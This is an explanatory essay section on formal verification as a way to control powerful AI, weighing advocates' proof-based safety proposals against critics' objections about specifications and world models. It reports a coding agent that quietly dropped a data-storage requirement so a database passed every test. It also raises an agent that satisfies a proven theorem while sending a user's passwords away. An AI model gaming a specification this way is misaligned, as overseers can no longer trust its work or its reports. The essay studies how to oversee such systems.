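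Some researchers want to apply this approach to the most powerful AI systems. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that this is the only reliable way to control machines more intelligent than people, because no amount of intelligence can produce a valid proof of a false theorem. They propose hardware that runs only programs with a checked proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts such a system needs: a world model that predicts the effects of an action, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof connecting the two.

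Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, whereas the serious dangers are in the physical world. Proving that a new molecule won't harm people would require a far more complete model of the human body than any that exists, as well as accurate data about those people's bodies. When someone asks a chatbot for advice, such as whether to leave a job, nobody can even write a formal specification of a good answer.

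Advocates reply that a specification can rule out particular harms, as the car's shield does, without defining everything good. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow world models that express uncertainty, so the result can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. Advocates add that a proof's validity doesn't depend on its length or how long it took to find, so better AI provers should make it possible to verify larger systems.

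The last reply has held up well for software. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, report that with AI doing much of the work, their company now attempts proofs that were out of reach a few years ago. But they find that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models, where Dickson expected trouble. In one case they discuss, Claude wrote a formal model of a software kit and produced 16 sets of fixes. The bugs were real, but a proof about such a model applies to the running code only if the model matches it.

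A gap in a specification matters more when a capable optimizer is trying to satisfy it. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data. The database passed every test, and a proof would have prevented the change only if the theorem had included that requirement. The natural specification for compression has a similar gap. It requires that compressing data and then decompressing it return the original, so a program that leaves the data unchanged meets it.

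People can also supply the missing judgments. Some protocols, including formal versions of debate between two AI systems, treat a task as a computation that occasionally asks a person a question. Zhang and colleagues explain that these protocols define correctness by the person's answers, and that an efficient verifier needs only a few of those answers to catch a wrong claim. This approach covers more tasks than a formal specification does, but any mistake the person makes carries over into the result.

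The programs that pursue the idea have so far kept to areas with usable models. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched its Safeguarded AI program in 2024 with £59 million and Dalrymple as its director. The plan was for an AI "gatekeeper" to check other systems' actions in areas such as electricity grids. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) mentions Signal Shot, an effort to verify the Signal messenger from end to end. Like the 123 libraries, Signal Shot concerns software, where the meaning of every instruction can be written down exactly. So far the evidence supports both the advocates' claim that AI makes proofs easier to produce and the critics' objection that easier proofs don't provide a world model.

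### Where nobody asks for a proof

An output can be checked even if the model that produced it has hundreds of billions of weights, and the guarantee stays valid if the developer later replaces the model. Few of the methods in the earlier sections can match this, but checking an output doesn't guarantee anything about the model itself.

An agent that writes proofs may also read files, run commands and edit code, as Claude did when it patched the libraries, but the kernel checks only the final proof. A patch could satisfy the no-crash theorem and still send a user's passwords to a stranger. If the developer then gives the same agent access to an email account, no theorem limits what it will send.
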